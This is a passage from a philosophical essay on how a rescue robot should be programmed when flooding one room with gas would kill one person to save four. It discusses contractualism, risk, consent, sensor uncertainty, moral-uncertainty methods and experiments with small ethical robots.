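- Never flood Room A: 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56.

All five are safer under the first rule, so it seems all five would choose it beforehand. Similarly, a patient whose illness has a 56% chance of killing her would normally accept an operation that cures it but has a 20% chance of killing her.

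The maximising rule gives the same answer because, when everyone is equally likely to be in each place, each person's risk equals the expected deaths divided by the number of people, which is 1/5 or 2.8/5 here. The rule with the fewest expected deaths is therefore also the safest for each person. In the Rescue case, always going to Room B leaves each person with a 0.2 risk, as in Saunders's shipwreck example.

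The argument assumes that the five care only about surviving. If such a fire happened in one building in 10,000 each year, the rule to flood would reduce each person's yearly risk from about 1 in 18,000 to 1 in 50,000. But someone could reasonably accept the higher risk to work in a building where no machine would ever kill her.

### Harsanyi and the veil of ignorance

The economist John Harsanyi argued that an impartial person would choose as if they had an equal chance of being anyone affected, and would therefore choose the option with the highest average well-being. He also proved a theorem that doesn't rely on this imaginary chooser. Bradley, writing on impartial evaluation, describes a similar result. If moral evaluation is rational in the sense used in decision theory, and no option can be better overall unless it is better for somebody, then we must rank options by a weighted sum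 of people's expected well-being.

The result requires everyone to assign the same probabilities. Mongin and Pivato (2018) emphasise that Harsanyi's theorems do not extend well to the framework most economists prefer, in which people form their own probabilities. The five workers could disagree about the probabilities too. If one of them thinks the fire would kill each person in B with probability 0.2, she puts her risk without flooding at 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. This is lower than her risk of 0.2 with flooding, so she prefers the rule never to flood.

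People who agree on the probabilities can still choose different rules. Nyholm (2018), in *The ethics of crashes with self-driving cars*, describes two proposals based on what people would choose out of self-interest. Jan Gogoll and Julian Müller argue that everyone should want all cars to minimise harm, because this gives each person the best chance of surviving a crash. Derek Leben follows Rawls, who imagined people choosing principles behind a "veil of ignorance" that hides their own position. Leben thinks people choosing this way would protect whoever is most vulnerable in a crash.

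Under Leben's approach, the robot in the Fire case would leave the gas off. Flooding gives the person in A no chance of survival, while holding back leaves everyone with at least a 30% chance. But the robot would also have to hold back if a thousand people in B each had only a 1% chance of survival, since that is still better than none. Few people would choose that rule for their own building, so Harsanyi's reasoning is more convincing here.

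### Hare and Frick

In *Should We Wish Well to All?* (2016), Caspar Hare argues that we should do what is expectedly best for everybody. He rejects moral theories that sometimes forbid this, including those with constraints. He starts from dealings with one person, where it is fine to act in that person's expected interests. Many such dealings can together make up one dealing with a group.

Suppose only one worker is in the building and the robot cannot tell which room she is in. If her chances are as before, releasing the gas lowers her risk of death from 0.56 to 0.2, so it is best for her. The robot could reason the same way about each of the other four, and one release of gas would serve all five.

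A defender of constraints can accept the first step and reject the last. When there is only one worker, the person who runs the risk also stands to gain, and Room A may be empty. When there are five, someone is certainly in Room A and the robot kills that person, even though the gamble would be acceptable for each worker alone.

Johann Frick (2015), in *Contractualism and social risk*, reaches a similar conclusion to Hare's from contractualism, the theory that Scanlon defends. Rüger (2018), in *On Ex Ante Contractualism*, sets out his main example. A virus will kill a million children unless they receive one of three vaccines:

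- Vaccine 1 saves every child but leaves each with one paralysed leg.
- Vaccine 2 gives each child a 99.9% chance of surviving unharmed and a 0.1% chance of dying.
- Vaccine 3 saves 999,000 children unharmed but is useless for 1,000 children whose names are already known.

Vaccines 2 and 3 lead to about the same number of deaths. Frick would still choose Vaccine 2 first and Vaccine 3 last, because he compares complaints before the outcome and gives each one less weight the less likely the harm is. If life with a paralysed leg is worth 8 to a child and life in full health is worth 10, Vaccine 1 gives each child an expected value of 8 and Vaccine 2 gives 9.99. Someone who cared only about one child would therefore choose Vaccine 2, whichever child it was. The 1,000 children in the third group have a much stronger complaint because they face certain death.

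This approach could appeal to people who deny that a rescuer may add up different people's losses. Under it, the number of people in Room B matters because it changes each individual's prospects, so nobody has to combine their claims. Scanlon once assessed complaints by their outcomes but has changed his position, and he credits Frick's work.

But the children who die after receiving Vaccine 2 die of the virus, while the person in A dies from the robot's gas. The example therefore supports going to B in the Rescue case better than it supports flooding. In *Ethical Accident Algorithms for Autonomous Vehicles and the Trolley Problem*, Nyholm (2023) recalls a 1996 example of Kamm's that is closer to the Fire case. Designers must program a driverless ambulance either to reach the hospital as fast as possible, even if it hits pedestrians, or never to hit pedestrians to save time. Suppose the first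 program saved ten patients for every pedestrian it killed, and everyone was equally likely to be a patient or a pedestrian. The program would lower everyone's risk of dying beforehand, but it seems as wrong for the ambulance to drive over people in its way as it does for the rescuers' jeep in Foot's example. Anyone who defends the gas because it lowers everyone's prior risk has to defend this ambulance too.

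### When the robot can see who is in the room

Rüger objects that Frick's approach makes too much depend on ignorance. In his example, a villain holds 26 hostages in glass boxes and makes you choose where he shoots. If he shoots at the one box made of ordinary glass, the hostage inside dies. If he shoots at the other 25, the heavy glass keeps those hostages alive, but flying debris disfigures them and reduces the value of each life from 10 to 9.5.

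If you can see that Zeta is in the ordinary box, a contractualist would say you should save her, because her complaint is far stronger than anyone else's. If the boxes are opaque and each hostage is equally likely to be in the ordinary one, shooting at that box gives each hostage an expected value of 25/26 × 10, or about 9.62, while shooting at the others gives each about 9.52. Frick's approach then implies that you should let one person die to spare 25 people a much smaller injury. Rüger cannot see why making the boxes opaque should change the answer.

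A robot could cause the same reversal by reading a name badge. Before it reads the badge, each of the five workers has a 0.2 chance of being in Room A. Afterwards, one named worker is certain to die if the robot releases the gas, and she has a stronger complaint than anyone in Room B. It would be strange if reading a badge could make a permissible killing wrong.

Frick's defenders could reply that people should judge the rule when the designer adopts it and that the robot should then keep to it. This avoids the reversal, but they need to explain why the earlier moment matters more. The person in A can say that accepting the rule was once in her interest but no longer is. The reply also has little to do with robots, since a fire service could adopt the same rule for human crews years before a fire.

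Fixing the rule in advance does not guarantee agreement either. Mahtani (2017), in *The ex ante pareto principle*, argues that a person's prospects can depend on how we describe that person. Under the rule to flood, a worker identified by name has a 0.2 risk of death, but "whoever is in Room A" has a risk of 1, even though these may be the same person. Flooding is therefore best for everyone under the first description but not under the second. *Frege's Puzzle and the Ex Ante Pareto Principle* adds that almost every policy choice allows many rival descriptions of the same people.

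*Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk* suggests discounting complaints only for objective risk, not for our ignorance. On this view, the designer can perhaps treat the workers' future positions as a matter of chance. But once the fire has started, the person in A is already there, and the robot's failure to recognise her does not reduce her complaint.

### A patient who is always in Room A

In a hospital, Room A might belong to a patient who cannot leave her bed, while four other people always sleep in Room B. Under the rule to flood, her risk is 1 and the others have none. Without flooding, she has no risk and each of the others has a risk of 0.7. The average risk is the same as in the office, 0.2 with flooding and 0.56 without, but the patient now bears all the risk of flooding to protect the others.

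People in less extreme positions have the same complaint. If someone is in A with probability *q* when a fire starts and otherwise in B, their risk is *q* with flooding and (1 − *q*) × 0.7 without it. Flooding is better for them only if *q* is below about 0.41. A resident who spends half her time in A has a 0.5 risk under the rule to flood and a 0.35 risk without it, so she should reject the rule even if all her neighbours gain from it.

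Frick's own approach protects the bedridden patient. When people's interests conflict beforehand, he compares individual claims and satisfies the strongest. Hers is the strongest because she would go from complete safety to certain death, while each person in B would lose only a 0.7 chance of living. A designer cannot avoid this conclusion by not finding out who sleeps where. Frick lets decision-makers rely on average prospects when finding out more would be too burdensome, but hospital staff already know which patients cannot get up.

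This protection could fail if everyone in B were certain to die without the gas. Their claims would then be as strong as the patient's, and a contractualist who lets numbers break ties would sacrifice her. Frick also accepts that large numbers can override the strongest claim. He would rescue one trapped miner instead of spending the money to reduce 100 other miners' risk of a fatal accident from 3% to 1%. With 1,000 other miners, the same reduction would prevent 20 expected deaths, and he thinks contractualism then "goes too far" in favouring the one. Rüger replies that a theory loses much of its value if it borrows other principles whenever its own give the wrong answer. A direct ban on killing protects the patient more reliably than a comparison of risks.

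### Notice, consent and a different building

A sign on the door of Room A would help only people who could move elsewhere, such as an office worker who could choose another desk. Knowing about a danger is also not the same as agreeing to it.

Consent is more promising, because it would lift the constraint. But a patient who has to accept the rule to receive treatment has little real choice, and visitors, children and unconscious people may never have agreed to it. Knowing that the rule would be good for the five office workers doesn't show that they agreed to it either.

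Even when people have genuinely agreed to the rule, the designer must decide whether they can withdraw. Suppose the person in A signed freely last year and now shouts that she has changed her mind. If the robot respects this, the rule may fail whenever someone in A is awake to object. If it ignores her, it kills her over her protests, and Quinn's complaint applies again: her refusal counts for nothing. Holding her to the agreement is more defensible if she has relied on it for years, but others should not enforce a promise to let oneself be killed.

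Compensation such as lower rent or better medical care would help people who face a higher risk, and could make some of them willing to accept it. *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* argues that Frick's kind of contractualism cannot explain why the victims of a beneficial but risky practice should receive compensation afterwards. If the rule was in a victim's interest when it began, her family seems to have nothing to complain about, though most families would disagree.

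The best answer is to change the building, either by putting the bedridden patient somewhere that never needs the gas or by installing an extinguishing system that people can survive. If five residents took turns in Room A instead, each would again have a 0.2 risk, but moving sick people has its own dangers. The philosopher Allen Wood, whom Nyholm quotes, thinks the only real moral issue in cases like the trolley problem is how someone allowed the situation to arise. That goes too far for a firefighter already in the corridor, who still has to act, but it is good advice for a designer, who may have years to remove the danger.

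### Whether the death is premeditated

In Popular Science's *The Mathematics of Murder*, the law professor Michael Cahill warns that carmakers could be more vulnerable to lawsuits because they choose whom to sacrifice "far in advance, in the comfort of corporate offices". The philosopher Patrick Lin argues in the same article that machines with better sensors and faster processors seem to have a greater responsibility to make better decisions. These points suggest that if the robot floods Room A, its designer cannot use haste or panic as an excuse, because somebody decided calmly that it should kill the person there.

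Acting in haste does not fully excuse people either. BBC Science Focus' *Could your self-driving car choose to kill you?* describes a South African bus driver who swerved to avoid two cyclists in 2015. The bus overturned, three passengers died, and the police talked of prosecuting him for "culpable homicide". Still, we would judge him more harshly if he had planned the swerve the week before.

Premeditation usually makes a killing worse because it shows that the killer wanted someone dead and had time to reconsider. A designer doesn't want anyone to die and hopes the rule will never apply. Societies also plan for deaths they expect. Quartz's *The problem with the trolley problem* notes that national regulators have for years set safety limits in fields such as track maintenance and new drugs. But regulators usually accept a risk that something will go wrong, while a robot that floods A kills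 someone by working as intended.

The charge of premeditation also applies to the other rules. A designer who forbids the gas decides in advance to leave four people in a fire that will probably kill most of them. As Cahill recognises, even choosing at random is something the company decided on beforehand. A defender of constraints can answer that planning to kill is worse than planning not to save, but this is the original distinction between doing and allowing harm, and the planning adds nothing to it.

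The extra time does mean we can expect more of the designer, who can look for alternatives, consult the people at risk and publish the rule. The bioethicist John Harris, whom Nyholm also discusses, thinks society should settle matters of life and death through slow and careful legal and moral deliberation. People have time for that only if the rule is fixed in advance.

### Trolleys, cars and rescue robots

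Nyholm and Jilles Smids argued in 2016 that programming a car for accidents differs from the trolley problem in three ways. A designer has to consider everything that matters morally in real traffic, while the trolley problem includes only a few such facts. Philosophers tell students to ignore moral and legal responsibility when they think about the trolley problem, but it can't be ignored after a real crash. A designer also has to estimate risks, whereas the person at the trolley switch knows what will happen.

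All three differences apply to rescue robots. They are good reasons not to copy a verdict about trolleys into a robot's software, but they do not make the distinctions behind that verdict irrelevant. If it matters whether the robot endangers someone who was safe, it still matters when the designer is unsure how the fire will spread. Nyholm later held that the trolley comparison is at least indirectly useful, because working out where it fails shows what matters in real crashes.

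The argument for minimising harm applies differently to cars and rescue robots because a car in an unavoidable crash is itself the danger. It is like the driver in Foot's original tram case, who will kill somebody on either track. A rescue robot is more like Thomson's bystander, since people send it to help and it did not start the fire. Someone can therefore want cars to hit as few people as possible and still object to flooding Room A. This difference does not affect the argument for going to Room B in the Rescue case.

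Cars may also have a safe default, whereas a rescue robot has no equally safe one. Davnall (2019) argues in *Solving the Single-Vehicle Self-Driving Car Trolley Problem* that braking in a straight line is always less risky than swerving.

### Letting the occupants choose

In Robohub's *An ethical dilemma* (2014), the philosopher Jason Millar argues that designers should often let users decide. In his example, a child falls in front of a narrow tunnel, and a driverless car must either hit the child or swerve into the wall and kill its passenger. He compares the passenger's choice to a patient's decision about chemotherapy or resuscitation, which doctors may not normally make for the patient. He calls engineers' making such a choice for a driver "paternalism by design". He accepts that asking users about every possible crash would be impractical, and would have designers ask only when the choice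 is serious enough.

The medical comparison works when the passenger chooses to sacrifice himself, but not when he chooses to hit the child, who has as much at stake and no say. Lin raised a related objection, calling adjustable settings a "terrible idea" because some people might choose racist ones. As a compromise, Nyholm suggests letting people choose within limits, for example to be more altruistic than the rules require.

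In the Fire case, this compromise would let each occupant sign a waiver allowing the robot to flood the room they are in with gas if this would save more people. Nobody could sign for anyone else. The robot would need to recognise who had signed, and would not release the gas on anyone who had not.

The difficulty is that each person does better by not signing. For the five office workers, one worker's risk of death would be:

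| | The other four sign | None of the other four signs |
|---|---|---|
| She signs | 0.2 | 0.76 |
| She does not sign | 0 | 0.56 |

If the others sign and she doesn't, the robot will save her when she is in B and leave her alone when she is in A. Everyone has the same incentive, so purely self-interested workers would all refuse, and each would face a risk of 0.56 instead of the 0.2 they would face if they all signed. This is a prisoner's dilemma, which is why Gogoll and Müller want the same settings for everyone.

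The workers could solve this problem with an agreement that takes effect only if all five sign. Each would then choose between 0.2 and 0.56, and so would have a reason to sign. In the hospital, the bedridden patient could keep the gas off by refusing to sign. Such an agreement suits a small workplace with a stable staff. In a hotel or a railway station, where the occupants change every hour, the robot would almost never have everyone's consent.

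## Acting without knowing the facts or the right theory

The calculations so far assume that the robot knows who is in each room and how likely the fire is to kill them. In a real fire, it would have only estimates, based on cameras whose view smoke can block and software that predicts how the fire will develop. Its designer may also be unsure which moral theory is right.

### The break-even point

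If someone is certainly in Room A, flooding causes one expected death. Holding back causes 4*p*, where *p* is the risk to each of the four people in Room B. The maximising rule therefore favours flooding when *p* is above 0.25.

Now suppose the robot is unsure whether anyone is in Room A, and let *q* be the probability that one person is there. Flooding an empty room kills nobody, so flooding leads to *q* expected deaths. The robot floods when

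*q* < 4*p*

| Risk to each person in B (*p*) | The robot floods if the chance that A is occupied (*q*) is |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | below 0.2 |
| 0.1 | below 0.4 |
| 0.2 | below 0.8 |
| above 0.25 | anything, including 1 |

If the number of people in B is uncertain, the robot can replace the 4 with the expected number. If the gas puts out the fire only half the time, flooding prevents only half of the 4*p* expected deaths, so the condition becomes *q* < 2*p*.

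The formula also shows when the robot should look into Room A first. Suppose *p* is 0.2 and *q* is 0.5. Flooding at once leads to 0.5 expected deaths and holding back leads to 0.8. Looking first and flooding only if the room is empty leads to 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, so looking is worthwhile if the delay adds less than 0.1 expected deaths. In the original Fire case, *p* is 0.7 and the robot would flood whatever it saw. Under the maximising rule, it therefore has no reason to delay at all to check whether flooding would kill someone, unless it could then get the person out.

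The robot has to act on its evidence, which can mean choosing an option it knows is not the best. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* quotes the philosopher Frank Jackson's example of a doctor who has three drugs for a patient's minor skin complaint. Drug A would very probably relieve the complaint without curing it. One of drugs B and C would cure it completely and the other would kill the patient, but the doctor cannot tell which. The natural answer is that she should give drug A, although she knows one of the others would be better.

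### How well robots see people in smoke

Tests of detection software usually measure precision, the share of its detections that are people, and recall, the share of the people present that it detects. Recall matters more for a robot that might release gas, because a room with an undetected person in it looks empty to the robot.

In *VIF-YOLO*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) combined ordinary and infrared images to detect people in smoke, and reached the best recent figures, 99.2% precision and 99.3% recall. They photographed five volunteers in three indoor settings filled by a smoke machine, and set aside 30% of those images for the test. There was no fire, and they warn that extreme heat can distort infrared images and reduce accuracy.

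*Local Variance-Guided Adaptive Infrared–Thermal Sensor Fusion Framework for Human Target Detection* (Shen, Diao and colleagues, 2026) reports 99.89% recall in simulated smoke, which means the software missed about four of the 3,772 people labelled in the test images. But most of these images were flipped or brightened copies of 942 originals, so the test was less varied than its size suggests. The images also averaged only about one person each. Shen and colleagues expect the software to miss some people in extremely dense smoke and say that crowded scenes need further work.

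Accuracy is lower outside the laboratory. *Survey on Reconnaissance Autonomous Robotic Systems for Disaster Management* gives an accuracy of 85–92% for identifying people or vehicles in field tests, and about 67–75% for detecting people with the lighter programs used on robots with little computing power. Radar can see through smoke, but *What Limits mmWave Human-State Sensing for Robot Perception?* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that radar units small enough for a robot misplace a person's joints by tens of centimetres at a distance of a few metres. An error of that size could place someone leaning against a thin wall in the wrong room.

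A missed detection can reverse the robot's decision. Suppose Room A is a hotel bedroom at night, and one guest is there in 800 of every 1,000 fires. The risk to each person in Room B is 0.1, so the robot should flood if *q* is below 0.4. It looks into A and detects nobody. For simplicity, assume it never mistakes an empty room for an occupied one.

- With 99.3% recall, it misses the guest in about 6 of the 800 occupied rooms and correctly finds 200 rooms empty. The chance that this room is occupied is 6/206, or about 0.03, so it should flood.
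- With 75% recall, it misses the guest in 200 of the 800 rooms. The chance that this room is occupied is 200/400, or 0.5, so it should not flood.

The robot has the same blank image either way. If its designer took the recall figure from a test with a smoke machine, and recall in a hot corridor is actually 75%, the robot will flood when its own rule, applied with the correct figure, would forbid it.

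### How well software predicts the fire

The risk to the people in B depends largely on whether the fire reaches flashover, when almost everything flammable in a room ignites at once. *How AI Could Alert Firefighters of Imminent Danger* (2021) describes P-Flash, a program from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology that predicts flashover from a building's heat detectors, even after some have failed. Its developers trained it on simulated fires in a three-bedroom house. It correctly predicted flashover a minute ahead in about 86% of the simulated fires they had set aside for testing.

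The researchers then tested the flashover prediction system on data from 13 real fires in a house matching the simulated one, with a warning time of up to 30 seconds. It did well when the fire began in an open area such as the kitchen, but could almost never predict flashover when the fire began in a closed bedroom. Temperatures had risen nearly twice as fast in the real house as in the simulations, probably because a small closed room traps heat.

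Newer programs do better, though mostly on simulated fires. NIST reports that its later program FlashNet reached 92.1% accuracy at best, with 30 seconds' warning, across 17 kinds of simulated home. Andy Tam, one of the developers, told Federal News Network that accuracy was about 85% on experimental data the team had not used to train the model. *Machine Learning Based Forecasting for Building Fires* (Tam, Fang and Ding, 2026) describes tools that still rely on synthetic data.

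Xue, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *EviFlash*, tested a program that warns of approaching flashovers, using simulated fires in buildings with three and six compartments. It raised almost no false alarms but missed about 17% of the approaching flashovers in the smaller building and 13% in the larger one. The tests used equal numbers of moments with and without an approaching flashover, but in the training data for the larger building, moments without one were about 69 times as common. At that ratio, about one alarm in five would be false if the error rates stayed the same.

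A missed flashover can change what the robot should do. Suppose someone is certainly in Room A, and half of all fires like this one reach flashover. Each person in B has a 0.9 chance of dying if flashover happens and a 0.05 chance if it doesn't. The program gives no warning. If it normally catches 83% of flashovers and never raises a false alarm, the chance of flashover is about 0.15, so *p* is about 0.18 and the robot should leave the gas off. But if the fire started behind a closed bedroom door, where the program almost never gives a warning, the lack of a warning is no evidence against flashover. The chance of flashover is still 0.5, *p* is about 0.48, and under the maximising rule the robot should flood.

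The maximising rule works under any amount of uncertainty as long as the probabilities are right. The evidence gives little reason to trust those probabilities in a real fire, especially when the options come out nearly equal. A designer should lower the robot's confidence whenever conditions differ from those of the tests, and have it report which tests its probabilities come from.

### Constraints and risk

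A designer who accepts the constraint against killing has to decide how likely a death must be before the constraint applies. If any chance is enough, the robot can never use the gas, because no sensor can rule out a child under a bed. Requiring certainty would mean that the constraint never applies, because even a clear picture of a person could be a mistake. The obvious solution is a limit in between, such as letting the robot flood a room when it is at least 95% sure that the room is empty. This is a limit on probability, unlike the threshold for the amount of harm at stake.

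Jackson and Smith (2006), in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*, raised a problem for this solution. In their example, a skier is about to set off an avalanche that will kill ten people, and he may or may not be doing this deliberately. The only way to save them is to shoot him, which a constraint against killing the innocent forbids if he doesn't know what he is doing. The problem arises when there are two such decisions to make.

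In a version with the robot, two fires threaten two groups of people, and the robot can stop each fire by flooding a different room. It is 96% sure that each room is empty, so flooding either one passes the 95% test. If the two probabilities are independent, the chance that both rooms are empty is 0.96 × 0.96, or about 92%, so flooding both fails the test. If the robot must save people whenever the constraint allows it, it must flood each room but must not flood both. This contradicts the principle that an agent who must do each of two things must do both, which is also used in the argument against true dilemmas.

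Because of this contradiction, the robot would flood both rooms if its software considered one action at a time, but only one room if it compared complete plans. With 17 rooms, each 96% likely to be empty, the chance that all of them are empty is just under half, even though flooding any one of them would pass the test.

Part of this is less strange than it sounds, because permission to do each of two things does not always include permission to do both. A patient may be allowed to take either of two painkillers but not both. However, the painkillers interact, whereas gas in one room does not affect a person in the other. It is also harder to accept that the robot must do each of two things and must not do both than to accept a limit on permissions.

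*Deontology, individualism, and uncertainty, a reply to Jackson and Smith* (2008) defends the limit by basing the constraint on what each individual can object to. If one person might be in the first room and a different person in the second, each faces a 4% risk. Nobody faces the combined risk of 7.84%, so nobody has a stronger objection to flooding both rooms than to flooding one. But if a single caretaker might be in either room, with a 4% chance of being in each, she would face an 8% risk from flooding both, and the robot should flood at most one.

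This is a good answer for two rooms, and it explains why the caretaker's case is different. It is less convincing for a designer whose robots will flood a hundred rooms over the years. At 96% certainty they would kill about four people, even if no individual faced more than a 4% risk. Someone who refuses to add up risks to different people has to say that this total doesn't matter, much as Taurek said of the number of deaths.

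A designer could instead apply the 95% limit to the whole emergency. Flooding one room would then use 4 points of the robot's 5-point allowance, and the robot would have to leave the other group to the fire. That group could reasonably ask why its rescue depends on what happened down another corridor. The designer would also have to decide whether the allowance covers a fire, a year or the robot's working life, and it is hard to see a principled reason for choosing any of these.

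Whether a risk falls below the limit also depends on how the robot divides up the possibilities. Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, makes this objection to theories that ignore any possibility below a certain probability. Suppose a robot ignores anything with a chance of less than 5%, and there is a 4% chance that someone is by the window and a 4% chance that they are by the door instead. The robot ignores both possibilities if it considers them separately, but if it considers whether anyone is in the room, the chance is 8% and it has to take the risk seriously.

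A deontologist can avoid all these jumps by giving the risk of killing a weight instead of a limit. If killing one person is as bad as allowing *k* deaths, a *q* chance of killing someone counts as *k* × *q* deaths, and the robot floods when *k* × *q* is less than 4*p*. Two floodings then count exactly twice as much as one. This is the best reply for a designer who has to write a working program, but an absolutist cannot accept it, because it would allow the robot to kill someone who is certainly in Room A if there were enough people in Room B.

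### When the designer doubts the theory

A designer may find the arguments for constraints fairly convincing and those for utilitarianism slightly more so. In *Moral Uncertainty*, MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020) hold that people in this position should maximise expected choiceworthiness. An option's choiceworthiness according to a theory is how strongly that theory favours it. The designer multiplies each option's choiceworthiness according to each theory by their credence in that theory (their confidence that it is true), adds up the results for each option, and picks the option with the highest total.

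Suppose the designer has a credence of 0.6 in utilitarianism and 0.4 in a view on which one killing is as bad as *k* deaths allowed. It is simpler here to add up how bad each option is and pick the lowest total:

- Flood Room A: (0.6 × 1) + (0.4 × *k*) = 0.6 + 0.4*k*.
- Do not flood: (0.6 × 2.8) + (0.4 × 2.8) = 2.8.

Flooding is the better choice if 0.4*k* is less than 2.2, which means *k* must be below 5.5. Someone certain of the second view would flood only if *k* were below 2.8. The break-even value of *k* rises to 19 with a credence of 0.9 in utilitarianism and falls to about 3.6 with a credence of 0.3.

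In *Why maximize expected choice-worthiness?*, MacAskill and Ord (2020) argue for this method over two simpler ones. Under My Favorite Theory, the designer follows the theory they find most credible, so here the robot floods however large *k* is. But utilitarians disagree about what well-being is. If the designer divides the 0.6 equally among three versions of utilitarianism, each gets 0.2 and the constraint view becomes the favourite at 0.4. The robot then leaves the gas off, even though the designer's total credence in utilitarianism is still 0.6.

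My Favorite Option avoids this by choosing the action that is most likely to be right. Flooding is right under all three versions of utilitarianism, so it still has a 0.6 probability of being right. But this method ignores how much is at stake on each theory. It would have the robot flood even if the killing were a catastrophe under the constraint view and flooding were only slightly better under utilitarianism.

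Maximising expected choiceworthiness has the opposite weakness. If the constraint is absolute, *k* is infinite, and the view outweighs everything else even at a credence of 0.01. MacAskill and colleagues call this problem fanaticism. A designer who is almost certain that an absolute ban is wrong could still end up with one.

### Why *k* has no agreed scale

The constraint view does not determine whether *k* should be 3, 30 or 3,000. Many deontologists would not use a number at all. They hold that the robot must not kill the person in Room A, which makes flooding worse than holding back but does not specify how much worse.

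Even a deontologist who offered a number would leave another one undecided. The calculation assumed that allowing one death is equally bad on both theories, but the theories might not share a unit. Suppose everything matters *s* times as much on the constraint view as it does on utilitarianism. Flooding then wins if

*k* < 2.8 + 2.7/*s*

When *s* is 1, this gives 5.5 again. When *s* is 2, the break-even value falls to 4.15, and when *s* is 0.5, it rises to 8.2. Utilitarianism and the constraint view each describe how bad deaths are compared with other things their supporters care about, but neither includes a rate for converting its values into the other's.

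The best argument for setting *s* at 1 is that the two views may differ only about killing. If both imply that the robot should go to Room B in the Rescue case, for the same reason and with the same urgency, it is natural to use one allowed death as the common unit for comparing them. This argument applies only to constraint views that give deaths a measurable weight.

### Voting and bargaining

Voting needs no common unit. Each theory gets votes in proportion to the designer's credence in it, so with two options, flooding wins by 0.6 to 0.4. With more options, MacAskill and colleagues use methods from the study of elections, such as the Borda count, in which an option scores a point for every option ranked below it.

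Suppose the robot can also spray water at the door of Room B. The expected number of deaths is then two, but the robot kills nobody. Utilitarianism ranks flooding first, spraying second and holding back last. If *k* is above 2.8, the constraint view ranks spraying first, holding back second and flooding last.

| Option | Points from utilitarianism | Points from the constraint view | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
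| Flood Room A | 0.6 × 2 | 0.4 × 0 | 1.2 |
| Spray the door | 0.6 × 1 | 0.4 × 2 | 1.4 |
| Do nothing | 0.6 × 0 | 0.4 × 1 | 0.4 |

Spraying wins as a seemingly sensible compromise, but a useless option could win in the same way. Instead of spraying, the robot might be able to play a recorded warning that everyone in the building has already heard. If both theories rank this barely above doing nothing, it also gets 1.4 points and beats flooding.

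Variance voting is harder to manipulate. It uses the distances between options as well as their order, but rescales them so that each theory's scores have the same spread. If *k* is 10, it picks spraying when the robot has a working hose and picks flooding when the only alternative is the useless recording. It still requires a value for *k* within the constraint view, but no exchange rate between the theories.

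Bargaining gives each theory an imagined negotiator. The negotiator for the constraint view might secure a ban on flooding occupied rooms in return for a strict duty to attempt every permitted rescue, however great the burden on the fire service. In a single Fire case, the negotiators can trade little except chances of getting the option they prefer. The result depends on the fallback, meaning what happens if talks fail, which neither moral theory specifies. If each side's fallback is the option it likes least, a standard bargaining formula that weights each side by credence would have the robot flood in 60% of such fires, chosen at random. If the fallback is that the gas stays off, the negotiator for the constraint view already has what they want and need not concede anything.

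Voting has a drawback for a robot. If flooding and doing nothing are the only options, every voting method here favours flooding because 0.6 is more than 0.4, so one engineer's slight preference for utilitarianism would decide whether the person in Room A dies. With the expected-choiceworthiness sum, the designer at least has to state a value for *k*, which others can challenge. A fire service could calculate the sum with several values of *k* and several people's credences, and allow flooding only if nearly every result favoured it.

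Better information about Room A can also make the disagreement matter less. With the same credences and a *q* chance that someone is in A, flooding is the better choice if *q* × (0.6 + 0.4*k*) is below 2.8. If the robot is certain that A is occupied, *k* must be below 5.5. The limit rises to 12.5 at *q* = 0.5 and to 173.5 at *q* = 0.04, so even people who think killing is a hundred times worse than letting die could agree to flood a room that is very probably empty.

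## What happened when the rules were programmed

Researchers have programmed many of these rules, mostly into simulations and small laboratory robots. In *Implementations in Machine Ethics*, Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues (2020) found papers describing 48 machines with some form of ethics built in. Three assessors sorted the papers by moral theory and, after several rounds, still disagreed about four. Physical robots with such rules are rarer. Vanderelst and Winfield (2017) knew of only two research efforts that had given a robot moral principles, including Winfield's own.

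None of the systems in this section has rescued or harmed a real person. They are useful to study because a programmer must decide details that a philosopher can leave open, and most of the failures came from those details.

### Two robots heading for a hole

*Towards an Ethical Robot* (Winfield, Blum and Liu, 2014) reports the best-known experiment. It used small wheeled robots in an arena of 2.2 by 1.8 metres, with a 60-centimetre square serving as a hole. One robot, the rescuer, had to reach a goal beyond the hole. Another stood in for a human. The stand-in could avoid obstacles but could not detect the hole, and it drove straight towards it.

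Every half-second, the rescuer's software simulated about 30 possible moves for ten seconds each and predicted the danger to both robots. In a simplified example with four moves, Winfield and colleagues score danger as 0 for a safe outcome, 4 for a slow collision and 10 for a fall into the hole.

| Rescuer's move | Danger to the rescuer | Danger to the stand-in |
|---|---|---|
| Ahead and left | 0 | 10 |
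| Straight ahead | 10 | 10 |
| Ahead and right | 4 | 4 |
| Stand still | 0 | 10 |

If the stand-in is equally safe whatever the rescuer does, the rescuer chooses a move that is safe for itself. Otherwise it chooses the move least dangerous for the stand-in. Here it moves forward and to the right, risking a collision. The stand-in then detects an obstacle and turns away from the hole.

With one stand-in, the rescuer succeeded in every run. The researchers then added a second stand-in at the same distance from the hole. *On internal models part 2* (Winfield, 2014) reports the results of 33 runs. The rescuer saved one stand-in in 16 runs and both in 3. It saved neither in the other 14 (42%), although Winfield thought there was clearly time to save one.

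The cause was the way the rescuer scored its moves. A position scored higher if it was near the goal and, when a stand-in was in danger, higher still if it was near that stand-in. When two stand-ins were in equal danger, the scores gave neither priority. The software also restarted its calculation every half-second and kept no record of which stand-in the rescuer had been heading for. This helped with one stand-in, because the rescuer could correct its predictions as it got closer, but with two it sometimes drove towards one, turned towards the other and reached neither in time.

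Suppose both stand-ins will reach the hole in six seconds and the rescuer needs four seconds to reach either. If it drives towards one for a second and a half and takes as long to drive back, it has three seconds left and loses both. The successful rescues depended on chance, because the robots never started at precisely the same place and moment. The rescuer sometimes detected danger to one stand-in first and was already on its way.

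Winfield and colleagues could have added a rule for choosing between the two, but they thought such a rule should have an ethical basis instead of an engineering one. Leaving it out was reasonable, but without it the robot often saved neither, the worst outcome available. Defenders of the maximising rule and of lotteries would all have wanted it to save one.

A coin toss would have helped only if the robot kept to the result. If it tossed again every half-second, the chance of four tosses in a row agreeing would be 1 in 8. A reader of Winfield's blog quoted a passage from Isaac Asimov's novel *The Robots of Dawn* that describes a better procedure, in which a robot facing an exact tie picks an option at random and then sticks to it.

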